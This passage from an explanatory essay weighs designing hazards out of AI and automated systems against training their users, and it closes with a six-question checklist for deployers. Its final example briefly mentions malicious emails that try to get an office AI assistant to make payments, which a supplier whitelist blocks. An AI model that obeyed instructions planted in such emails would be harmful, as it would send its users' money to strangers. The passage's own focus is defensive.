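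The opposite worry is that safety by design is paternalistic. The hospital drug block stopped prescriptions that doctors had good reasons to write, and a developer that removes every risky feature decides for millions of people which risks they may take. Howard and Schulte's principle of autonomy applies here too, since a safety system can take away workers' control over their own decisions just as a demanding system can.

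Paternalism is a much weaker objection when somebody else bears the risk. An adult who understands a companion chatbot's drawbacks can reasonably choose to talk to it, but a firm can't decide for its customers to let a careless agent handle their medical records. Removing a hazard that nobody wants, such as an assistant's unused ability to pay strangers, doesn't insult anyone's judgement either.

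Design can also leave people unprepared. If software handles nearly every dangerous situation, operators get little practice for the rare one it can't handle. A driver who has relied on automatic braking for five years may react more slowly when it fails. This is a good reason to keep automatic braking but have drivers practise in a safe place with it switched off.

An employer can address both worries without giving users less protection or more blame. It can build in the strongest controls it can find, teach people what to do when those controls fail, and investigate the system first after an accident. Training becomes unfair when the employer uses it to justify leaving out a guard or punishes people for missing something they couldn't have seen. A record of what a vehicle's sensors detected would protect the driver from unfair blame better than proof that the driver attended training.

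### Before choosing a course

A deployer who is considering training can ask six questions:

1. Could the firm, its vendor or another company remove the hazard or block it automatically? If so, do that first and train people only for the risk that remains.
2. What exactly should people do differently, and when? "Be careful with AI" is too vague to teach or test.
3. Will they have the information, time and authority to do it?
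4. What happens if one person forgets once? If the result could be a disaster, or could hurt people who had no say, training can't be the main protection.
5. Can the firm test the skill in realistic conditions a few months later, including whether people reject things that are fine?
6. If a trained person still makes the mistake, will the firm look for a fault in the system before blaming that person?

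For the firm with the office assistant, training all staff to recognise malicious emails adds little, because the bank's list of approved suppliers already blocks the payments those emails request. A half-hour lesson for the bookkeeper on verifying new suppliers is more useful, because the list can't show whether a new supplier is genuine, and the firm can test the skill three months later.
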